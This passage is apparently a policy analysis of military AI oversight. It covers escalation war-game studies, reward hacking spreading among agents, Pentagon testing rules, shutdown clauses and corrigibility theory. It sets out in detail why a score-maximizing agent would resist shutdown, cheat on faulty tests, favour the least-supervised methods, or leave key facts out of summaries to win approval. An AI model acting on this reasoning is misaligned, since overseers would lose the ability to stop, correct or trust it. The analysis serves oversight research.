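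The other models in the games made much the same mistake. In one match, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold on the last turn. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the game's random-accident rule then turned into all-out war. Under the exact form of the rule of three, 18 turns without such a step support an upper bound of about 15% on its chance per turn. But that calculation assumes all turns are alike, and the last turn before the deadline was very different from the others.

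Twenty-one games is a small sample, and Payne notes that each deadline came with its own scenario, so other features of the scenarios may explain part of the difference. The models were also playing a game that somebody had to win, which is not how a staff officer would use a planning tool. The result is therefore poor evidence of how often a fielded agent would escalate. It is better evidence that a record from one set of conditions may not carry over to another, because the models played so differently under deadlines, which armies work to all the time.

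Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to full surrender. No model chose any of them in any condition, even when it was losing. A commander might value that in an agent or be horrified by it, but would want to know about it beforehand.

A second study repeated the same questions far more often. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models. They expanded these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences about the stakes. They asked each model every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The researchers come from CSIS and Scale AI, which advertises "agentic warfare", so they had no obvious reason to make the models look unreliable.

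When a model was given the same escalation prompt five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A tester who asked each question only once would have missed this variation. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had reported that language models in war games escalated suddenly and with no reliable pattern. The newer study makes it possible to distinguish between variation due to the situation and variation that remains when the situation is identical.

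Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation, with all five answers matching on 72% of prompts, but it also chose nuclear use more often than any other model, though in only 1.9% of its answers. Behaviour in one field also did not predict behaviour in another. Gemini and the Chinese model GLM both rejected arms-control agreements about 70% of the time, but only GLM was among the most forceful models in a crisis. If developers split a campaign agent's work into separate uses, as the defined-use clause encourages, good results in one use would be weak evidence of how the agent would behave in another.

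Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from running a campaign, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Experienced officers might also give inconsistent answers if asked the same question five times. But the format also made the test easier than the real task, because the models chose from at most five options written by the researchers, whereas the campaign agent would have to come up with its own.

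### Testing agents singly and fielding them in groups

The trial arithmetic assumes that failures are independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, suggests that they may not be when agents can see one another's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which had to solve programming problems where one of the automatic tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could accept the failure, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to get past the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

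Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the agents used the same model and had the same rule against cheating.

These figures show that a test of single agents could miss how far cheating would spread in a group. For a group of 20, the single-agent rate implies an average of 1.4 cheats and a 77% chance of at least one (1 − 0.93²⁰). If the system accepts one cheat and the other 19 agents see it, about 18 of them can be expected to follow. Even a much lower single-agent rate would leave this danger, because one accepted cheat is enough to start the spread.

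The cheat also spread when the system caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

In a hypothetical military version, several agents report how many supply trucks they have stopped, and an automatic check counts any truck that disappears from the drone video as stopped. One agent finds that it can make trucks disappear by moving the drone. If the check accepts the result and the other agents can read the log, they may copy the method, and the army may soon have reports of many stopped trucks while supplies still reach the enemy.

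There are good reasons not to apply the numbers directly. Every task in the study was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced the cheating, and none of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. But the study shows that a model that passes when tested alone can fail when it works with other agents. The directive requires an analysis of emergent behaviour, which gives testers a basis for insisting on trials of the whole group. In those trials, the swarm's 20 munitions would need to fly together, and the campaign agent would need to work with the other agents it will direct.

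### Current test guidance and who applies it

Section 3 sets out duties, while more detailed Pentagon documents supply the methods. The most formal of these, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and requires testers to keep a set of test data that developers never see. It also comes closer to a predictability requirement than any of the three policy texts, because testers must evaluate how well users can "predict and interpret actions" of the system, including when it leaves its expected range of performance. The manual sets no pass mark, but evaluating the campaign agent on this measure would give officials the kind of evidence that the phrase "function as anticipated" does not specify.

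However, the manual as issued in December 2024 excludes generative AI (which includes language models) and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error to get a higher score). A developer would most likely build a campaign agent with these two techniques. The manual was to cover them once test procedures for them had matured. It concentrates on AI that learns from labelled examples, so the swarm's software for recognising howitzers is well within its scope.

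Two guidebooks from 2025 partly fill the gap, although neither is binding. One is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. The other is the autonomy guidebook that puts the number of conditions in the trillions. It covers systems that act physically in the world and leaves out "human decision aids that do not physically act", so it would exclude an agent that only proposed plans but would probably cover one that directed drones. The autonomy guidebook also lists requirements that are "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined" as a common problem, and "reduce the enemy's ability to fight" fits that description.

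The manual's exclusions do not exempt anything from Section 3. A weapon with a language model still needs rigorous and realistic trials, but the operational testers have to devise the procedure themselves. A cautious official could refuse approval because there is not yet an accepted way to test such a weapon, while a less cautious one could accept whatever procedure the testers devised, since the directive does not define "rigorous".

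Fewer people are now available to make such judgements. Congress created the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to check the armed services' own trials of major weapons. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memorandum of 27 May, Hegseth ordered cuts to functions that he called redundant and non-essential. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the staff would shrink from 94 to 46 and that contractor support would end within seven days. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

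The services still run their own tests, and a smaller office may well get weapons to the troops sooner. Former officials accepted both points in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, but warned that the Pentagon would lose its independent check. The evidence so far supports the warning. In 2026 GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of 173 weapon systems. The office has nearly four systems for each of its 46 staff, including administrators. Scanlon (2026) reported in July, in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, that weapons had reached the troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness and survivability as a result.

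This matters particularly for AI because much of Section 3 depends on the same office. New operating states are retested, and data is collected after fielding, "as directed by" its director. If the office has nobody free to notice that a software update has given the swarm a new state, the directive's rule may never be applied. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports, which will make such changes harder for outsiders to notice too. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that a separate office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

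The update to the directive could add to the pressure on testing. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the department would limit the risks if the revision compressed testing and verification (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He was worried about attacks on friendly troops and civilians.

### The testers' reply

The CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), an information sheet from the Pentagon's AI office, says that the complexity of AI "makes testing all operating conditions impossible" and concludes that testing must continue after fielding. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook develops this into a method. Testers start with small experiments on single components, then test whole systems in simulation, and then run live trials. They combine the results into one argument for the system's safety and keep testing after the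 military has accepted the system.

This is a strong reply, because real operations provide the fair sample that a simulator cannot. If 30 brigades use an agent for 100 nights without a failure, that makes 3,000 brigade-nights, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate per night. The early stages can also be fairly low-risk. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, pointed out in its recommendations on Pentagon testing that a failure in an uncrewed system does not carry the same risk to life as one in a crewed system. Testers can therefore let a drone make mistakes that they could never allow in a crewed aircraft.

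If the army replaces the underlying model every 90 days, 30 brigades can collect at most 2,700 nights of evidence on each model, so the bound never falls below about 0.11%. Nights on the same front are also not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent nights would.

Monitoring also finds a failure only after it has occurred. If each of 30 brigades had a 0.1% chance of failure a night, the first failure would come after about 33 days on average. The army could learn from a wasted jammer with little loss, but it would learn too late from a strike that the enemy took for the start of a nuclear attack. Staged fielding therefore works well for mistakes that people can notice and tolerate, but poorly for rare mistakes with very large consequences.

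The guidebook's best tool against the second kind is runtime assurance, in which a simpler program checks a complex one while it runs and intervenes when the complex one reaches a limit. The checker might block any order that is not on an approved list. Testers can examine the checker much more thoroughly than the agent, because it only has to compare orders with the list, not predict the agent's plans. But someone has to write the list, and a checker that reads one order at a time can approve 20 orders that are harmless individually but harmful in combination.

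The guidebook describes how systems that keep learning in service can "drift" away from the performance they need, or overwrite most of their original training, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. If the agent changes in either way, its good behavior on earlier nights does not show how it will behave afterward.

Evidence from one stage of deployment may also not apply to the next. A careful army would let the campaign agent schedule reconnaissance flights first, then assign jammers, and only much later order air strikes. Each stage gives the agent more actions to choose from. After a year of faultless reconnaissance, the army would know a good deal about how the agent schedules flights, but very little about whether it would destroy a bridge that a nearby town depends on, because it had never been able to order a strike.

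## Detecting unintended behaviour and switching a system off

Tests cannot settle whether the campaign agent would destroy the bridge, so a commander who fields it also needs a way to stop it. All three policy texts call for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon and NATO list both abilities under "governability".

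### How the clause changed

The Defense Innovation Board's first draft, from 2019, covered systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior", but did not specify who or what would stop them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, some members thought this was too risky, and the board added the words "human or automated". Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* reports that one member, the computer scientist Danny Hillis, wanted a reliable off switch that either an operator or an automatic trigger could use. The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019) records that the board approved the amended wording unanimously.

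The principles Esper adopted in February 2020 no longer contained either phrase. Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, attributed most of the changes to lawyers. He said the new wording kept the board's "spirit and intent".

| Text | What to detect and avoid | How the system stops |
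|---|---|---|
| Board's proposal, 2019 | "unintended harm or disruption" | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" |
| Pentagon principles, 2020, and directive, 2023 | "unintended consequences" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" |
| NATO principles, 2021 | "unintended consequences" | "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" |
| Declaration, November 2023 | "unintended consequences" | "the ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating" |

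Removing "escalatory" left testers with no specific behaviour they had to look for, because it was the only kind the Defense Innovation Board had named. The scope of the clause stayed the same, since the board's wording also covered "other behavior". Escalation is easy to miss because each step may be a lawful and reasonable response to the enemy's last one. The board was concerned about AI systems on opposing sides reacting to one another, and compared the danger to a "flash crash", in which trading programs drive a market down within minutes.

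Without "human or automated", the Pentagon's clause no longer specifies what kind of switch a system needs. A timer that shuts down a drone or an officer with a radio could satisfy it. The clause also leaves unclear whether the department or the AI system must be the one "possessing the ability" to detect unintended consequences, whereas the board clearly meant the AI system. An agent that checks its own plans for unintended consequences relies on the same model of the world it used to make them, so a separate monitor or a well-informed officer would catch more.

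The Declaration became weaker during 2023. The February version, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, called on states to design military AI with the ability to detect unintended behaviour and the ability to switch a system off. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* calls for "appropriate safeguards" against failures and gives the two abilities as examples. Steene and Jenks explain in their Lieber Institute commentary that safeguards should be stricter where a failure would do more harm. They mention the automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react much faster than a person could.

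### Stopping a weapon in time

For weapons, the directive requires "transparent feedback on system status" and clear deactivation procedures. If a weapon needs senior review, officials have to check both before fielding it. The procedures apply to a weapon's "functions", so a ship's crew could turn off automatic firing and leave the radar running.

Only the Department of Defense's definition of an operator-supervised weapon sets a time limit for stopping it, which is "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has failed. Operators therefore have to notice the problem, decide what to do and get the command through within that limit.

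Suppose a munition in the imagined swarm takes 15 seconds to dive, and an officer needs 20 seconds to recognise a wrong target and call off the attack. The officer cannot prevent the first wrong hit, but can prevent a second if the munitions dive four minutes apart. If all 20 dive at once, the officer cannot prevent any. Whether the swarm counts as operator-supervised therefore depends partly on how fast it attacks, and software that maximizes hits may attack quickly to hit the howitzers before they can move.

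Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from senior review, including those that defend crewed ships and staffed bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" by missiles or other objects. The exemption makes sense militarily, but these attacks also leave a supervisor the least time to step in.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how an override can fail. Both involved Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire with or without an operator's approval. It had no open-ended goal and no objective that staying switched on would advance.

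On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, published in 2004, found that the Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The jet did not respond to the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

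This crew had the simplest possible override, which was to hold their fire, but they had no information that contradicted the computer. The investigators concluded that if the crew had waited longer, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2012 directive, describes the accident in *Army of None* (2018). The launchers were on standby and could not fire. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered them made ready, thinking the crew would still decide whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

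The Defense Science Board, another group of Pentagon advisers, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the alarms would then have been false, and a crew would have had about a minute to decide whether each one was real.

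A Patriot battery would probably satisfy the governability clause, because its operators can deactivate it. Officers supervising the campaign agent would often have more time than a Patriot crew. But they would find it harder to recognise a mistake, because they would have to judge a plan with hundreds of parts, some of which look odd because the agent found something its staff had missed. Stopping the agent also does not undo what it has started. A false report of a retreat keeps circulating, and munitions already in the air keep flying unless someone recalls them separately.

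The Patriot computer misled its crews only through error. Unintended behaviour is even harder to detect when a system conceals what it is doing. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 and at times tried to hide what they had done.

### When shutdown lowers the score

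The clauses require that people or machines be able to stop a system. An agent that maximizes a score often has a reason to resist being stopped, and the clauses do not address this.

Suppose the campaign agent will score 10 if it keeps running and 0 if someone switches it off first. If the chance of a shutdown is 30%, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it can avoid the shutdown by doing something that lowers its score by 1, its expected score is 10 − 1 = 9. A maximizer therefore avoids the shutdown. It does this because being switched off would prevent it from scoring, so nobody has to program it with a fear of death or a wish for power.

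More generally, if *p* is the chance of a shutdown, *V* the score the agent would lose and *k* the cost of avoiding it, avoidance pays whenever

*pV* > *k*.

Here *pV* is 3 and *k* is 1. If officers were less inclined to use the switch, so that *p* fell to 5%, *pV* would be 0.5, which is less than *k*, and the agent would leave the switch alone. A maximizer therefore has more reason to resist supervision when it is stricter.

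Replacing the maximizer with a satisficer does not reliably solve the problem. With a threshold of 7, the satisficer may either accept the risk of shutdown or avoid it. If the threshold is 8, only avoiding the risk meets it.

The argument does not apply to the ship gun, because the gun has no action that affects its switch. Removing such actions from *A* would protect the campaign agent's switch too, but this is difficult for an agent that directs other systems and devises its own subtasks. The argument also assumes that the agent calculates expected scores and takes the switch into account. Language models do not have a single explicit score when they are in use, so it is an empirical question how closely an agent built on one would follow the arithmetic.

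In a footnote to its governability principle, the Defense Innovation Board called concerns about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands" "not unreasonable". The board also raised the question of whether people should be able to disable AI systems completely. It noted that the Pentagon already uses weapons that nobody can recall after a certain point, and that a higher standard for AI "could constrain the Department". It gave this as its reason for framing the principle as it did.

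The board's supporting document also recommended "safe interruptibility, where appropriate", an idea from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. In one example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops it from working outside. The robot may learn that outdoor work brings little reward, and stay inside even on dry days. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods avoid this distortion and others can be adapted to avoid it. But an agent that plans ahead can find a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has never been shut down. None of the three policy texts mentions interruptibility.

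### Corrigibility

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong named the missing property in *Corrigibility* (2015). An agent is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though its goal would normally give it a reason to resist. They set four conditions. The agent must tolerate or help with attempts to change it or shut it down. It must not try to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair, or at least report, broken safety measures. And when it modifies itself or creates other systems, it must preserve people's ability to correct it.

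The governability clauses cover only part of the first condition, since they require that shutdown be possible but not that the agent tolerate it. The fourth condition is especially important for the campaign agent because that agent works through subtasks and other machines, which could keep running after a switch stops the coordinator.

Soares and his co-authors examined whether developers could build corrigibility into the score. Rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the switch works only if the reward is exactly right. If the reward is below 10, the agent still loses by being switched off. If it is 12, the agent's expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6, and the agent gains by getting someone to press the switch.

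One proposal sets the reward so that the agent expects the same score whether or not it is shut down. With a reward of 10 in this example, the agent expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10 if it leaves the switch alone. If it gives up 1 point to avoid shutdown, it expects only 9, so it no longer has a reason to interfere with the switch.

But an indifferent agent also has no reason to maintain the switch or to build subordinate systems that obey it. If maintaining the switch lowers the agent's expected utility from 10 to 9.5, the agent lets the switch fail. Soares and his co-authors found no proposal that met all their requirements, and left the problem open.

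### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, 2017) describes an agent that does not know exactly what its user wants, so it can learn from the user's decision to switch it off.

Let *U* be a plan's true value to the commander, which the agent can only estimate. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let an officer decide. Carrying out the plan gives E[*U*] on average, and switching off gives 0. If the officer allows exactly the plans with positive value, waiting gives

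E[max(*U*, 0)],

which is never less than either alternative. The agent gains by waiting whenever it is unsure whether the plan would do more good than harm.

For example, suppose cratering a road has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the commander and a 30% chance of being worth −10 because a town depends on it. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Waiting for an officer who always decides correctly has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the officer blocks the plan if it is harmful.

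Real officers make mistakes. If the officer decides wrongly with the same probability *e* whether the plan is good or bad, waiting gives 7 − 10*e*, which is better than 4 only if *e* is below 30%. In this example, the agent accepts the officer's control only while the officer is less likely to be wrong than the plan is to be bad. If the agent becomes 95% sure that the plan is good, it accepts the switch only from an officer who is wrong less than 5% of the time. An officer with a minute to decide and poor information, like the crew that shot down the Tornado, might not meet that standard.

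The result therefore depends on the agent remaining uncertain about its goal and expecting its supervisors to judge well. The campaign agent as described does neither. If its score is the number of supply trucks stopped, it treats that number as its goal and learns nothing about the score from an officer's objection. Any chance that the officer will block a high-scoring plan only lowers the score the agent can expect. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that even an agent designed to be uncertain can ignore a shutdown command if its developers gave it a mistaken model of what people want.

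### Microsoft's draft code

Some companies now tell their models directly to accept shutdown. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models on 14 September 2026. BNN Bloomberg reports that the code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft code thus addresses whether an agent is willing to be stopped, which the military texts leave out.

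It also changes the agent's calculation. If avoiding a shutdown counts as failure and scores 0, the agent does better by accepting the risk of being switched off, which scores 7 on average. This works only if training catches violations reliably enough. If it catches a fraction *q* of them and scores the rest at 9, avoidance averages 9(1 − *q*), which is less than 7 when *q* is above about 22%. If the chance of a shutdown rises to 90%, accepting the risk averages only 1, and training has to catch about 89% of violations.

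The code is still a plan. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page document should guide model development from 2027. It is not yet known whether models trained on it will accept shutdown under pressure. The code covers only Microsoft's own models and does not require the Pentagon to choose models with such training.

An army would find the code's shutdown provision hard to adopt unchanged, because the enemy will also try to switch its systems off. The directive requires protection against interference by "unauthorized parties", so a weapon must reject a forged shutdown command and obey a genuine one. A simple score does not distinguish between the two, since obeying either stops the agent from scoring. Developers who reward an agent for staying in operation despite enemy interference may also teach it to resist shutdown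 by its commander. A military version of the code would need to specify whose commands the model must accept and how it can recognise them.

### Whether resistance already breaks the rule

On one view, the clauses don't need to mention incentives. The Pentagon requires the ability to deactivate a system, so an agent that prevents its own deactivation is in breach whatever its reasons.

This reading of the American text is correct, and it gives officials clear grounds to withdraw an agent that has resisted shutdown. Because the clause covers how developers "design and engineer" AI, a strict official could also demand evidence that an agent will not try to prevent shutdown before it is fielded.

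But the clause does not require that evidence, and an agent can pass every shutdown test while still having a reason to resist later. Suppose that in trials the agent controls few other systems, and avoiding shutdown would reduce its utility by 4. Its expected utility is 7 if it leaves the switch alone and 6, after that reduction, if it avoids shutdown, so it complies every time. The army then connects it to more systems, and the reduction shrinks to 1. Avoiding shutdown now gives 9, so the agent's best choice is to resist, even though the switch is the same and the test results are still accurate. Officials would learn of the breach only when they tried to use the switch, and would then need some other way to stop the agent.

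The wording also covers only part of what corrigibility requires. An agent that misled its operators into seeing no need to stop it would violate the second condition set by Soares and his co-authors. It would still satisfy the shutdown half of the clause, because the operators would still be able to stop it. The detection half might help if a separate monitor noticed the deception.

The reply is weaker for the other two texts. NATO requires the ability to "take steps" and mentions deactivation as one possible step, so an ally could argue that cutting the agent off from its weapons was enough. Under the Declaration, a state could field an agent that nobody could reliably switch off and argue that its other safeguards were appropriate.

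## Military AI that the weapons directive does not cover

The directive's rules on deactivation, testing, and operating time and area apply only to weapon systems. A developer who builds the campaign agent as planning software may not have to meet them, even if an army strikes whatever targets the agent proposes. The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles would still apply, but they are five short statements without the directive's procedures.

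### The exclusions

The Department of Defense directive covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force as well as bombs and bullets, so it can apply to a weapon that chooses which radars to jam. But paragraph 1.1.b lists seven things that the directive does not cover.

| Excluded | Example | Could it have an open-ended goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities | Software that breaks into enemy networks | Yes |
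| Unarmed platforms | A reconnaissance drone | Yes, within what it can observe or carry |
| Unguided munitions | An ordinary artillery shell | No |
| Munitions that an operator guides manually | A wire-guided missile | No |
| Mines | An anti-tank mine | No |
| Unexploded ordnance | A bomb that failed to go off | No |
| Systems that are not weapon systems | Planning software | Yes |

The directive's exclusion of shells, manually guided missiles, mines and unexploded ordnance matters little, because these weapons make few or no choices and mines have their own treaties. The other exclusions matter much more for an optimizing agent, because they depend on the type of system, regardless of how much harm it can do.

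Suppose the campaign agent plans to stop enemy trains by cutting power on a line that also supplies a hospital. If it sends a loitering munition against a substation, the directive applies to the munition and arguably to whatever selected the target. If it switches the substation off through the power company's network, the directive does not apply, even though the hospital still loses power.

The exclusion could also influence which method the agent chooses. Suppose the strike is worth 10 points but an officer refuses half of all strikes, while the intrusion is worth 8 and needs no approval. The strike's expected score is then 5, so a maximizer chooses the intrusion. In practice, separate rules govern military cyber operations, and commanders would probably require some approval for those too. But an agent with many methods available will favour the ones that people supervise least, unless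 its score or permissions prevent it.

The directive also does not cover early research. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy at the time of the 2023 revision, told reporters that it does not apply to science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. That phase includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. One example is COA-GPT, an Army testbed for battle planning with AI agents. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes communicating intent to machines as a major scientific hurdle and says leaders can direct the agents by drawing on a shared map. Researchers working on this problem also influence whether an agent's goal has an endpoint, at a stage when the directive does not apply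 to their work.

For weapons, the research phase ends at fielding, which the glossary defines to include any operational use, even of a prototype. An army therefore cannot use an experimental swarm in war and still classify it as research. This limit does not apply to planning software, because it is not a weapon at any stage.

### Why broad goals go to software

A weapon's hardware keeps its task fairly narrow. A loitering munition can only search, wait and dive, however sophisticated its software is. Planning software, cyber agents and battle managers (software that matches sensors and weapons to targets during a fight) can act in many more ways. Their users can also state goals in ordinary words, such as "delay the enemy's advance" or "keep the port closed", and let the software choose the method.

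Companies are selling agents for this work. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* presents them as ready to help commanders observe, orient and decide, three of the four phases of the OODA loop, a well-known model of combat. The directive deals mainly with the fourth, acting. Because Scale AI is a vendor, its paper is weak evidence that the agents work, though it is a good indication of where the company expects to sell them.

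Even for weapons, the directive's test for autonomy does not depend on whether a system optimizes. In 2020 a Pentagon official said he wanted AI in hypersonic weapons to "optimize flight characteristics". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) judged this irrelevant to the directive. Under that test, an optimizer could choose a missile's entire flight path without making the missile autonomous.

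### Where the campaign agent becomes part of a weapon

In the earlier example, the campaign agent sends the coordinates of fuel depots to a missile battery. If the agent only recommends the depots, it has not selected them, because the glossary allows software to cue "potential targets" to operators who keep control of the decision. A recommended depot becomes a selected target only when an officer approves it.

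| What the officer does | Who selects the depots | Category of the missile system |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each depot before launch | Officer | Semi-autonomous |
| Approves a list of 80 named depots with one click | Officer | Semi-autonomous |
| Approves "fuel depots in this province" | Agent | Autonomous |
| Has 60 seconds to cancel each strike | Agent | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if cancelling works in time |
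| Switches the agent on and leaves | Agent | Autonomous |

A weapon system becomes autonomous when it can strike without an answer from a person. Suppose a screen shows an officer one depot for 60 seconds. If the officer does not answer, a semi-autonomous system holds its fire, while an autonomous one launches the missile. A programmer could move the system from one category to the other by changing a default setting.

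Even when the missile system is autonomous, the agent may not clearly be part of it. The Pentagon's dictionary has long described a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people they need to be self-sufficient. If the missile battery has no other source of targets, the agent looks like necessary equipment. If several headquarters also send it targets, the battery can work without the agent, and a programme office could argue that the agent is a separate product. A developer who wants to avoid the directive therefore has a reason to connect the agent to many weapons instead of one, which would also give the agent more ways to act.

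### When approval takes seconds

The glossary does not specify how long an officer must look at a target, or what the officer must know about it, for the approval to count as selection. The missiles are therefore semi-autonomous whether the officer checks each target carefully or approves them all unchecked. Suppose the agent recommends 200 targets a day and 10 of them are wrong. An officer with time to check them properly might catch 80% of the errors, leaving two wrong strikes. A hurried officer who catches 20% would let eight through, and one who approves everything would let through all ten.

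Recent operations have been fast enough to make this a practical concern. American forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of strikes, with AI tools helping to manage the data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That is one target every 86 seconds on average, though the figure does not measure how long anyone spent on a decision, since many officers share such work and can prepare strikes well in advance. But The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, describes commanders who have 90 seconds to judge AI recommendations that they cannot fully audit.

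Fewer people may also take part in each decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the output is the same, each person is responsible for 100 times as much of it. Some of the other 1,980 people probably did clerical work that nobody needs to do by hand, but others may have caught errors, such as a school on a target list. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning involves many specialists, who check one another's work.

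Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, turn supervision into rubber-stamping. The organisation campaigns for AI regulation, but some officers share its concern. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau warns in *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* that people may come to validate a model's logic instead of challenging it. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

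Optimization adds a problem that more time would not fully solve, because the agent writes the summaries that officers read. In the earlier example, one plan stops 70 supply trucks by destroying a bridge on which a town depends, and the other stops 55 by cratering a road and jamming radios. Suppose officers approve the road plan 95% of the time, and the bridge plan 40% of the time if the summary mentions the town but 90% if it does not. With honest summaries, the bridge plan stops 0.4 × 70 = 28 trucks on average and the road plan about 52, so the agent recommends the road. If the agent can leave out the town, the bridge plan's average rises to 63. An agent scored on trucks stopped therefore has an incentive to omit the town, which is the fact the officer most needs, even though every strike requires the officer's consent.

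According to CNN, the law sets no explicit limit on where AI may be used in the steps leading to a strike. The directive also does not require a person to approve each target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, CNN reported. Human approval is valuable because it identifies someone who is responsible and gives that person a chance to refuse.

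A strict official could still object to hurried approval. The directive requires even semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a battery that gives its operator two seconds hardly allows this. But this requirement concerns the weapon's design, and the hurry may come from the planning software, which produces more recommendations than its users can examine. "Appropriate" also has no fixed meaning. Just Security notes that American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the term was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

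### Maven, Thunderforge and Agent Network

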